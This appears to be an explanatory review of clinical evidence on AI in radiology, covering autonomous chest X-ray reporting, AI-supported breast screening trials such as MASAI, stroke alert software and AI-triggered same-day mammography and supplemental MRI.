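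The societies were willing to start instead with AI software that finds emphysema, osteoporosis or fatty liver on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings get overlooked in the report. A mistake usually means an unnecessary follow-up, and the radiologist still reads the scan, so the proposal carries less risk than letting AI clear chest X-rays as normal.

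Both organizations joined three others, from Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, in a less absolute 2024 statement by Brady and colleagues. It would require autonomous AI to meet strict performance standards, and hospitals to monitor it continuously, train staff to recognize its failures and have a quick way to switch it off. But Brady and colleagues write that the methods for continuous monitoring are not yet mature, which means few hospitals could start using autonomous AI under these requirements.

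The RSNA held a debate on the question in December 2025. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that doctors no longer use the chest X-ray to make diagnoses. He said it has become a data point, like a white blood cell count, which pathologists don't re-verify each time. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that, for portable bedside films, Jha wants the software to report the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax. Klenske reports that Jha questioned the point of the AI if a radiologist must check every film.

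Warren Gefter, an emeritus professor at the same university, replied that current software is not accurate or comprehensive enough to interpret every chest X-ray alone. He gave examples of reports that mentioned an artificial hip on a chest film or compared the film with nonexistent earlier images. He also said that autonomous software would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which does not exist.

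The comparison with blood counts has merit, but laboratories have agreed reference ranges and regularly test their machines on samples with known values. Chest X-ray software has no agreed definition of normal and often no routine audit. Jha's argument is strongest for the bedside films, where the doctor has a narrow question and will take another film soon. It does not fit the smoker with weight loss, whose doctor is using the X-ray to look for cancer.

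In an informal poll on whether AI should interpret all chest X-rays alone, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. That question is broader than whether to use products like ChestLink, so the result is not a vote against them. Gefter himself said that AI does well at identifying normal films. He recommended that AI read the cases it is certain about and pass the others to radiologists, which is close to how ChestLink works.

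Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, wants to see no hallucinations before AI works alone. She estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain statements with no basis in the input, and in her comparison of four models the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. This is a serious objection to software that composes reports, but it applies much less to a program that chooses between a normal report and no report, because that program's typical error is to miss an abnormality.

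Report-writing software is nevertheless advancing in the United States, though radiologists remain in charge. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers First Read, an Aidoc tool that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

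### Caseload, training and patients' acceptance

Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and radiologists or residents spend three to four minutes on each. If the software cleared 15% to 20% of them with no human check, the hospital would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, or four to eight working weeks for one person. The true figure is probably lower, since normal films tend to be quick to read. This is a modest gain for a single hospital. The software would be more useful at night, when Leiden's residents do much of this reading with little senior help.

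The films that remain are harder on average. Nash and colleagues warn that reading only subtle and complex cases all day could tire radiologists and lead to more mistakes. Radiologists might also lose their sense of what normal looks like and start calling harmless variations abnormal, which would lead to more CT scans. Trainees would suffer most, because learning to call a film normal with confidence takes practice and can be harder than spotting disease.

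Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, teaching lists of normal films, and returning some of the cleared films to radiologists at random. Returning films at random would also supply the audit. If a hospital mixed 300 cleared films a month into its ordinary lists, it would get a running estimate of the miss rate and its radiologists would stay in practice. Trainees could also read some of these films, but their readings should not replace a radiologist's in the audit.

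Patients support AI in radiology much more than they support letting it report X-rays on its own. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. People might answer differently if they had to choose between an automatic report today and a radiologist's report in five weeks. But 5% is low enough that a hospital should not assume patients consent.

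Nash and colleagues recommend labeling automatic reports, telling patients who is responsible for the reports, and letting patients opt out. They would also let clinicians ask a radiologist to review any X-ray. In Britain, radiation law still requires a human to sign the report, so hospitals have time to find out how many patients and clinicians would use those options. If most patients opted out, much of the saving would disappear.

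## Replacing a human reader in breast screening

A hospital that lets software report normal chest X-rays removes their only human reader. European breast screening programs usually have two people read every mammogram, so they can replace one with software and still have a person look at each image. Swedish researchers have tested a version of this in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women.

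### Double reading, recall and arbitration

In double reading, two people examine the same mammogram, and each decides whether to call the woman back (a recall) for more images and sometimes a biopsy. When they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers, often two, make the final decision. Some British centers also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. In Sweden, a reader can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

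A second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 mammograms the second reader examines. In the United States, federal law governs who may read mammograms, and usually only one radiologist reads each, so there is no second reading to remove.

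Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screen that readers judged clear. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues note that in 20% to 30% of interval cancers, the previous mammogram already showed highly suspicious signs. If a screening program removes a reader who was catching dangerous cancers, the number of interval cancers should rise, so trials use that number as their main test of safety.

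### Three ways to remove human readings

AI can act as the second reader. One person and the AI read each film independently, and people arbitrate if the two disagree. AI can also decide how many people read each film, usually one for most women and two for those at high risk. In the most radical design, AI alone clears the lowest-risk films, and people read only the rest.

| Design | Human readers per film | Does a person read every film? | What the AI can settle |
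|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | One, plus arbitration if needed | Yes | That a film the first reader cleared needs no second look |
| AI sets the number of readers | One or two | Yes | That one reader is enough |
| AI clears low-risk films | None for low-risk films | No | That the woman needs no recall |

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* groups the last two designs together as ones in which AI decides how many humans, "if any", read the examination. They are better kept apart, because a program that goes from two readers to one still has a person who can notice what the software missed. If it removes the last reader too, no one can catch the mistake until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screen.

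### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to set the number of readers for each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Only 172 women opted out.

In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists could display marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the mammogram without them. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software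 produced no score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score before they began reading, which would normally raise a concern about anchoring. They wanted radiologists to be more hesitant to recall women from the low-risk list, where cancer is rare, and more alert on the high-risk list.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier screening results.

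| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. The rules required one reading for every woman, another for the 4,168 whose films scored 10 or had no score, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings, which gives almost exactly this reduction. The share of hours saved may be smaller, because nearly all the readings avoided were second readings of lower-risk films, which are probably quicker to read.

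AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with only 83 more recalls. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The increase came mainly from invasive tumors of 20 millimeters or less, while larger ones were about equally common in both groups. Screening can also do harm by finding cancers that would never have caused trouble, known as overdiagnosis. Low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase, but nine of the extra cancers were intermediate-grade and might add to overdiagnosis.

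The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the software placed in the top risk group, despite the instruction to recall them by default. If the software had been able to order those recalls itself, about 400 women would have been recalled in addition to the 1,110 the radiologists recalled. Hernström and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence for leaving the final decision to radiologists.

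But MASAI both removed the second reader from most mammograms and gave the remaining reader risk scores and marks. The scores and marks might account for all the extra cancers detected, and removing the second reader might have caused a few to be missed. A screening program that only reduced staff could not expect the same results.

### Non-inferiority

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. The MASAI team set the margin at 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out a larger rise in interval cancers.

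The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the confidence interval was below the limit of 1.20, so the new method passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%, which sets the limit at 1.15.

The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. In a program that screens a million women, that would mean between about 620 fewer interval cancers and about 320 more. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin by considering interval cancers together with reading workload. The choice was therefore partly a judgment about how much risk to accept in exchange for less work, and a country with plenty of radiologists might have chosen a stricter margin.

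The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If both groups had had 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, because most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening.

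The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer in the following two years. The other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. If AI led to earlier diagnoses, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screenings. The interval cancers are somewhat encouraging: 38 in the AI group were larger than 20 millimeters, against 48 with double reading, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, not as tested findings.

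### Google's system as a second reader

Two linked British studies, published in March 2026 and both co-written by Google employees, tested Google's software as a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The study counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later. On that demanding measure, the software flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the human reader.

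In a simulation that replaced the second reader with the software, cancer detection rose by at least 17.7%. But human arbitrators would have reviewed the software's recalls, and the simulation could not show what the arbitrators would have decided.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people do the arbitration. They took records from 50,000 women at two London centers, excluded about 9%, mostly because the software could not process the images, and identified 8,732 cases that needed arbitration with or without AI. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated these in pairs, as they would in the clinic. The table shows the share of cancers each arrangement would have recalled. In the figures before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts.

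| | Two people: before arbitration | Two people: after | Person and AI: before arbitration | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, because these are the cancers the original readers found. Before arbitration, a person paired with AI picked up more than twice as many future cancers as two people did, but nearly all of that advantage was gone after arbitration. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, which met the study's five-point non-inferiority margin but did not show an improvement.

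Arbitrators overruled 2,307 (74%) of the software's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, 80 of them for women whose cancer appeared later. Judging by the percentages that Warren and colleagues give, the software had flagged about 105 such women, so the arbitrators overruled roughly three-quarters of these recalls too. The similar rates suggest that early cancers and false alarms looked much alike to the arbitrators.

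Some of the decisions to overrule the software were reasonable rather than stubborn. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the software had marked the wrong place, and arbitrators who looked there and found nothing had good reason to reject its finding. Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the software does not use, for three-quarters of the overruled cases. An abnormality that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless.

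Skipping arbitration would not help either. With AI as second reader, arbitration prevented about 3,860 unnecessary recalls but missed about 117 cancers, or 33 unnecessary recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Even without arbitration, some of those 117 women would have been tested in the wrong part of the breast. Warren and colleagues suggest several improvements, including using software that compares earlier films and sending only its most confident recalls straight to the clinic. For now, human approval keeps false alarms manageable but gives up most of the earlier detection that was the software's main expected benefit.

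Replacing the second reader also shifts some work from ordinary reading to arbitration. The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, but the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one center and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still falls by 36% and 44% at the two centers. The financial saving may be smaller, because at some centers radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration.

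### Use in live screening

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google software at 12 London screening sites for about two months, without affecting anyone's care. It typically finished a film within 18 minutes, fast enough in principle for same-day follow-up, while the first human reading took about two days. But it initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

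The researchers had set the thresholds on films from around 2016, and the screening services had since changed. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason, since in the older data the recall rate was 10.9% with one newer model and 6.3% with its predecessor. After adjustment, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live second-reader design, the original settings would have overwhelmed the arbitrators with cases.

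AI affected care in Aberdeen, but only by adding a check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a service where two people read the films of all 10,889 women. The software, Mia, then flagged 1,345 women they had not recalled. Readers looked at these films again, usually for 30 seconds or less, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, which is a good return for little time. The researchers also calculated that human readings would fall by up to 31% if the service kept this extra check and AI replaced the second reader on films that both it and the first reader cleared. That part was a simulation, so it could not show how a lone first reader would behave if she knew that only software would check her work.

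At the Aberdeen service, 29% of the women's images never reached the AI because an old coding error caused a login session to time out after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two people read every film, so the fault did not make anyone's care worse. If AI were replacing a reader, the service would need to notice missing results promptly and call in a second person.

Britain's planned EDITH trial, with an announced size of nearly 700,000 women, should provide more evidence from live screening. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes it as a comparison of different AI tools across 30 sites. In March 2026, Warren and colleagues still listed the trial as upcoming.

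A simple two-group trial with more than six times as many women as MASAI could estimate the effect on interval cancers about two and a half times as precisely. EDITH's estimate for any single AI tool would be less precise than that if each tool were used for only some of the women.

### Low-risk films that no person reads

No published prospective trial appears to have actually left low-risk mammograms without a human reader. The closest is AITIC, a Spanish trial in Córdoba. Its abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. In the AI strategy, Transpara alone cleared the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

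The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, gives recall rates of 4.8% under standard reading and 5.5% under the AI strategy in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. This relative increase of 14.8% exceeded the trial's non-inferiority limit. There were about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found, which is close to the ratio of recalls to cancers under standard reading. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists in the AI strategy read only about a third of the examinations. All the recalls came from that third, so the radiologists must have recalled roughly 15% of the women whose examinations they read.

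Each woman's films went through both strategies. Two radiologists read every film in the ordinary way, including those the AI would have cleared. This allowed a fair comparison of detection, because any cancer the radiologists found in a film the AI cleared counted against the AI strategy. But it did not allow a comparison of interval cancers. If the AI cleared a film and the radiologists found a cancer in it, the woman had treatment, so the cancer the AI missed never became an interval cancer. The trial also could not show how carefully radiologists would read if software had actually removed two-thirds of their films.

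The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of how many cancers AI-only clearing might miss. The Transpara version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. In a program that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, clearing every film with a lower score would miss about 0.6 per 1,000 with the older version and 0.3 with the newer one. This is similar to the 0.44 per 1,000 that double reading adds over single reading.

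A more cautious cutoff would miss fewer cancers. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, proposed that people read only films that scored above 7. AI support on the remaining films might also find enough extra cancers to make up for those it cleared, as it did in Córdoba. But those extra cancers would be found in different women, so a higher total would not help a woman whose visible cancer was missed because no one read her films.

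### Evidence that screening bodies want

Britain's national program requires two human readers, so even using AI as the second reader would require a rule change. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the program, has worked with University of Warwick researchers on evidence standards for new forms of screening. LabMedica's *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests* reports that these standards cover surrogate outcomes, early measures that stand in for deaths or serious illness. Under these standards, early signs of benefit should be judged together with the full range of harms and the effects on the rest of the health service.

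The standards apply to AI, though they are not specific to it. Cancer detection and the interval cancer rate are both surrogate outcomes, but the interval cancer rate is closer to what matters to patients. By those standards, MASAI has supplied much of the evidence for one design, but no one yet knows whether that design changes how many women die of breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, already concludes that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of screening. That seems fair for a design in which a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

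MASAI tested only one AI system on one type of machine in one country, and its cost-effectiveness is unknown, according to experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. The trial also did not record ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that to check whether AI's sensitivity is within five percentage points of human readers' in a particular group, researchers would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, from that group. Few local services could collect that many for a small minority, so national programs would have to pool their data.

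AI-only clearing still needs to be tested in a trial that randomly assigns women, leaves one group's low-risk films unread by radiologists, and counts interval cancers over a full screening round. Researchers would have to justify the risk to those women beforehand, and results like AITIC's are a reasonable basis for proposing the trial. They could limit the harm by starting with a very low risk cutoff and having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films soon enough after each clinic to call women back.

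## Alerts, extra scans and referrals started by AI

Unlike software that clears low-risk mammograms, which removes a human reading, some AI programs add to a patient's care. They call a stroke team, move a mammogram to the front of the queue while the woman waits, select people for an extra MRI scan, or refer people with diabetes to an eye clinic. In each case, the output changes what happens to the patient before a specialist has approved it.

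| Action | What triggers it | Who can stop it | What nobody can undo | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke alert | Signs of a blocked brain artery on CT | The specialists who receive it | The interruption | Staff time, and perhaps a delay for another patient |
| Same-day mammogram reading | A high risk score | The radiologist or the woman | Any extra images she has had | A hurried schedule and sometimes needless imaging |
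| Extra MRI | A high score after a clear mammogram | The woman, or the screening program | The scan and its contrast injection | An MRI visit and sometimes a biopsy |
| Eye referral | Signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs | The family doctor or the patient | Very little | An unnecessary eye appointment |

Alerts, extra scans and referrals started by AI without prior approval are easier to accept because a person still decides on anything more drastic, such as removing a clot or taking a biopsy.

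### How a stroke alert works

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). A specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube passed up from the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, and much of that wait is for someone to notice the blockage on the scan and then gather neurologists, anesthetists and the procedure team.

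*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how Viz.ai alerts work at four Houston hospitals. When a patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram (a scan with contrast that shows the arteries), the scanner automatically sends it to Viz.ai's servers. Results come back in less than five minutes on average, often before the images appear on the hospital's viewing system. If the software detects a possible blockage, it sends a phone notification to everyone on the stroke team, who can view the images and message each other in the same app.

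FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) specifies that this type of product does not remove any case from the radiologist's reading queue or mark spots on the image, and that standard care remains the default for every patient. FDA authorized the first such device, Viz.ai's ContaCT, in February 2018. Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology* reproduces its intended use as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". The images on the specialist's phone are compressed and not meant for diagnosis. According to Innolitics, the specialist has to look at the full-quality images and talk to the treating doctor before making any decision about care.

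The parallel reading matters because the software fairly often misses blockages and raises false alarms. Methinks, another company's stroke software, has a stated sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 87.7% on plain CT, and 92.6% and 92.9% on CT angiograms. If 11% of suspected stroke patients have a large blockage, 1,000 patients would have the following results.

| | Plain CT | CT angiogram |
|---|---|---|
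| Correct alerts | 96 | 102 |
| False alerts | 109 | 63 |
| Blockages missed | 14 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 53% | 38% |

Patients whose blockages the software misses are no worse off than they would have been without it, provided the radiologist reads their scans as promptly as before. A false alert only takes up some of the team's time, because a specialist can look at the angiogram and call off the response. The same error rates would be unacceptable if staff stopped looking for a blockage whenever the software raised no alert, or if an alert sent the patient straight to the procedure room.

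Parallel reading doesn't remove every risk. FDA warns in its order that an alert for one patient may delay the reading of other patients' images. A radiologist who relies on the alerts might also read cases without an alert less urgently. A blockage the software missed would then be found later than it would have been before the hospital bought the software.

### Evidence on treatment times

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues ran a randomized trial at the Houston hospitals from January 2021 to February 2022. Switching alerts on and off for individual patients would have confused the staff, so the hospitals switched them on one after another, six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last. With this stepped-wedge design, a general improvement in stroke care is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software than with a simple before-and-after comparison.

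Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 11.2 minutes shorter with the alerts (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Before the alerts, this took about 100 minutes. Most of the reduction came after the CT scan began, as expected. Ninety days later, 42% of patients in the alert group were living independently, compared with 32% of the others, but in such a small trial this difference could easily be chance.

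Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, too large a drop for 11 minutes to explain. The researchers had no clear explanation, but noted that the alert group had fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, though neither difference was statistically significant. Crediting the software with the lower death rate would be unwise until another trial has a similar result.

The trial has two other limits that matter for judging alerts. It included only patients who went on to have a thrombectomy, so it doesn't show how often the software alerted a team unnecessarily. It also introduced alerts, images on phones and a group chat at the same time, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues accept that any of these could have saved time.

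*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), a newer study in Catalonia, suggests that the package may matter more than the detection. It covered two hospitals that can't perform thrombectomies and send patients to a larger center 30 to 60 minutes away. A neurologist at the larger center assesses each patient by video. The hospitals already shared images and had a well-rehearsed system, so the new element was the Methinks prediction. The researchers encouraged neurologists to transfer suitable patients based on a positive plain CT result, without waiting for an angiogram.

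The time from arrival to the ambulance request was 59 minutes for the 129 patients transferred before the software was introduced and 61 minutes for the 136 transferred afterward, and the adjusted difference was indistinguishable from zero. The time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes. Most of that reduction probably came from the two hospitals doing CT angiograms on more patients, up from 28% to 81%, which spared many patients a second scan at the larger center. Disability at 90 days was the same in both periods.

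The neurologists seem to have wanted to see the clot before sending for an ambulance, and the results partly support that choice. Of 62 patients whom the software rated as likely to have a blockage based on plain CT, 41 had a thrombectomy, as did 20 of the 69 it rated as unlikely. If a hospital had not transferred patients because of a low rating, some of those 20 would have missed an effective treatment.

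Several other studies do report faster treatment. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covers 970 thrombectomy patients in Gothenburg. Their median time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes before the software was introduced to 36 while staff were learning it and 35 once it was established. *Non-Contrast Computed Tomography-Based Triage and Notification for Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* reports shorter times and better outcomes with a product that uses plain CT. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could explain the improvements, a weakness the Houston trial avoided. Stroke centers are always trying to get faster, partly because their accreditation depends on it.

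The largest claim comes from England. Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*, reports that the share of stroke patients having a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at 26 hospitals with Brainomix software, compared with a rise from 1.6% to 2.6% at hospitals without it. Some of the doubling would therefore have happened anyway, and the rise was only 1.3 percentage points larger at hospitals with the software. Olive-Gadea and colleagues add that many of the comparison hospitals also had access to AI, and that hospitals in the software group used it for only 53% of their patients. The software may well be increasing the number of thrombectomies, but this study doesn't establish that it is.

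Alerts also help only when there is a delay they can shorten. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, cites a prospective study in which software that flagged bleeding in the brain did not speed up radiologists' reports. In the pulmonary embolism study described earlier, the alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. A hospital considering alert software should first find out where its patients wait. If the radiologist reads the scan within minutes and the patient then waits an hour for an anesthetist, detecting the clot sooner will help very little.

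By contrast, the AI tool with the strongest results for stroke patients sends no alarms. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) covers GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a randomized trial of more than 21,600 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. The software advises clinicians on a patient's care, and patients at hospitals using it had better outcomes than those receiving usual care. The trial provides little evidence about alerts, but it shows that software can also help in an emergency without acting before approval.

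### Same-day work-up after a mammogram

In the United States, radiologists usually read screening mammograms in batches after the women have gone home. A woman with a suspicious result is called back for more images and may need to return again for a biopsy. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten this process at a San Francisco public hospital where 92% of patients have public insurance or none.

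The study used Mirai, a free program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year from her mammogram alone. From December 2024 to June 2025, Mirai scored 4,145 mammograms and flagged 525 (12.7%) as high risk. On one or two days a week, when a research coordinator was available, flagged women could have their mammograms read while they waited. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 agreed to take part. The 410 flagged on other days received usual care and served as the comparison group.

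Of the 100 women, 94 had an immediate reading, and 92 of them had their result within half an hour. Radiologists asked for more images of 31 women, and 26 of those women had them taken the same day. The table gives median times for everyone flagged.

| Time from the mammogram to | Same-day group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| End of further imaging | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
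| Biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

The most important row is the wait for further imaging, which fell from five weeks to an afternoon. This spares women weeks of worry, and those who stay for the imaging can't miss a later appointment for it. Only one of the 31 women never had it. Biopsies also happened sooner, though staff still scheduled most of them as usual and only two women had one the same day.

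Among women who turned out to have cancer, the paper reports that the average time to a result was 99.1% shorter in the same-day group than in the comparison group. The average time to further imaging was also 99.1% shorter, and the average time to biopsy was 87.2% shorter. These averages cover only six women in the same-day group and ten in the comparison group, so one long delay could change them considerably. The same-day process almost certainly shortened the waits, but there were too few women to estimate the reductions to a tenth of a percent.

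Almost anyone involved can stop this process. The woman can decline and go home, and the radiologist can put off the reading on a busy day, which happened four times. The software only selected whose mammogram came first. A radiologist reads every image, and in this study she saw neither the risk score nor any marks on the image.

But it may still have influenced the reading. Radiologists recalled 31% of the women in the same-day group and 21.5% of the flagged women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that this was because the radiologists knew the same-day women were at high risk, and because it is easier to ask for another image when the patient is waiting outside. Of the 30 women who had the extra imaging, 17 needed no biopsy, seven had a biopsy that found no cancer, and six had cancer. The additional recalls may have been justified, since the same-day group had a higher rate of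 cancer (6% against 2.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The women were also partly self-selected, and the days offering the faster service were set by the coordinator's schedule rather than chosen at random. Self-selection is probably the smaller problem, since only eight of the 115 women refused. The more serious limitations are the small sample, the single hospital and the short follow-up, which was as little as three months. Nobody yet knows whether learning of their cancer sooner will improve outcomes for the women who had it.

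Women whom the software did not flag waited about as long for their results on the coordinator's days as on other days, so the flagged cases did not delay theirs. Eight of the 25 cancers found at screening were in unflagged women, who waited weeks for further imaging, no longer than before.

Whether a hospital can keep up depends on how many women it flags. The San Francisco hospital does about 31 screening mammograms per working day, so a 12.7% rate means roughly four immediate readings a day. Chung and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Friedewald's group, which expected to flag 14% of mammograms but flagged 29%. Google's software had much the same problem in London, where a threshold set on old films led to far too many women being recalled.

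A stricter threshold might work nearly as well. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports on a study in which two FDA-cleared programs caught half of the cancers found at screening while flagging one mammogram in 50. That rate would mean flagging about three women a week at the San Francisco hospital. BCSC's *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow Up*, from the research consortium behind the study, cautions that the number of women flagged would vary from day to day. It adds that clinics would need a radiologist on call, fast image transfer and free appointments for these women.

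### Extra scans chosen by AI

The San Francisco software changed only the timing of care. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI scores led to scans that women would not otherwise have had. The software scored only mammograms that human readers had already judged clear, so it could reopen cases but not close them. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, and half of those who joined, chosen at random, had an MRI scan.

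*AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a review, cites two earlier trials showing that extra imaging finds cancers that mammography misses. In the Dutch DENSE trial, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, interval cancers were more than 80% less common among the women who had the scan. That figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of MRI, because women who accept a scan may differ from those who decline. In the Japanese J-START trial, adding ultrasound for women in their forties raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and roughly halved interval cancers.

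MRI is too expensive and too scarce to offer everyone, so screening programmes have to choose which women get it. In ScreenTrustMRI, which used AI to choose them, MRI found about 64 cancers per 1,000 women scanned, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in the first round of DENSE, which selected women by breast density. The trials took place in different countries and with different women, so the comparison is rough, but the fourfold difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

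A false alarm here puts a greater burden on the patient than one in San Francisco. The woman has been told that her mammogram is clear, then hears that AI has flagged her as high risk. She makes another trip and has an injection of contrast, and the MRI may show something harmless that leads to a biopsy. Even at the Swedish rate, about 15 of every 16 women scanned have no cancer for the MRI to find. She can refuse at any point, though refusing is harder when she has just learned that she is at high risk.

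A high yield of cancers also doesn't show whether the scans benefit patients. The main outcome of ScreenTrustMRI is advanced breast cancer within 27 months, which includes interval cancers, invasive tumors larger than 15 millimeters and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Cancers found by the MRI are a secondary outcome. If most of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, finding them will barely reduce the number of advanced cancers.

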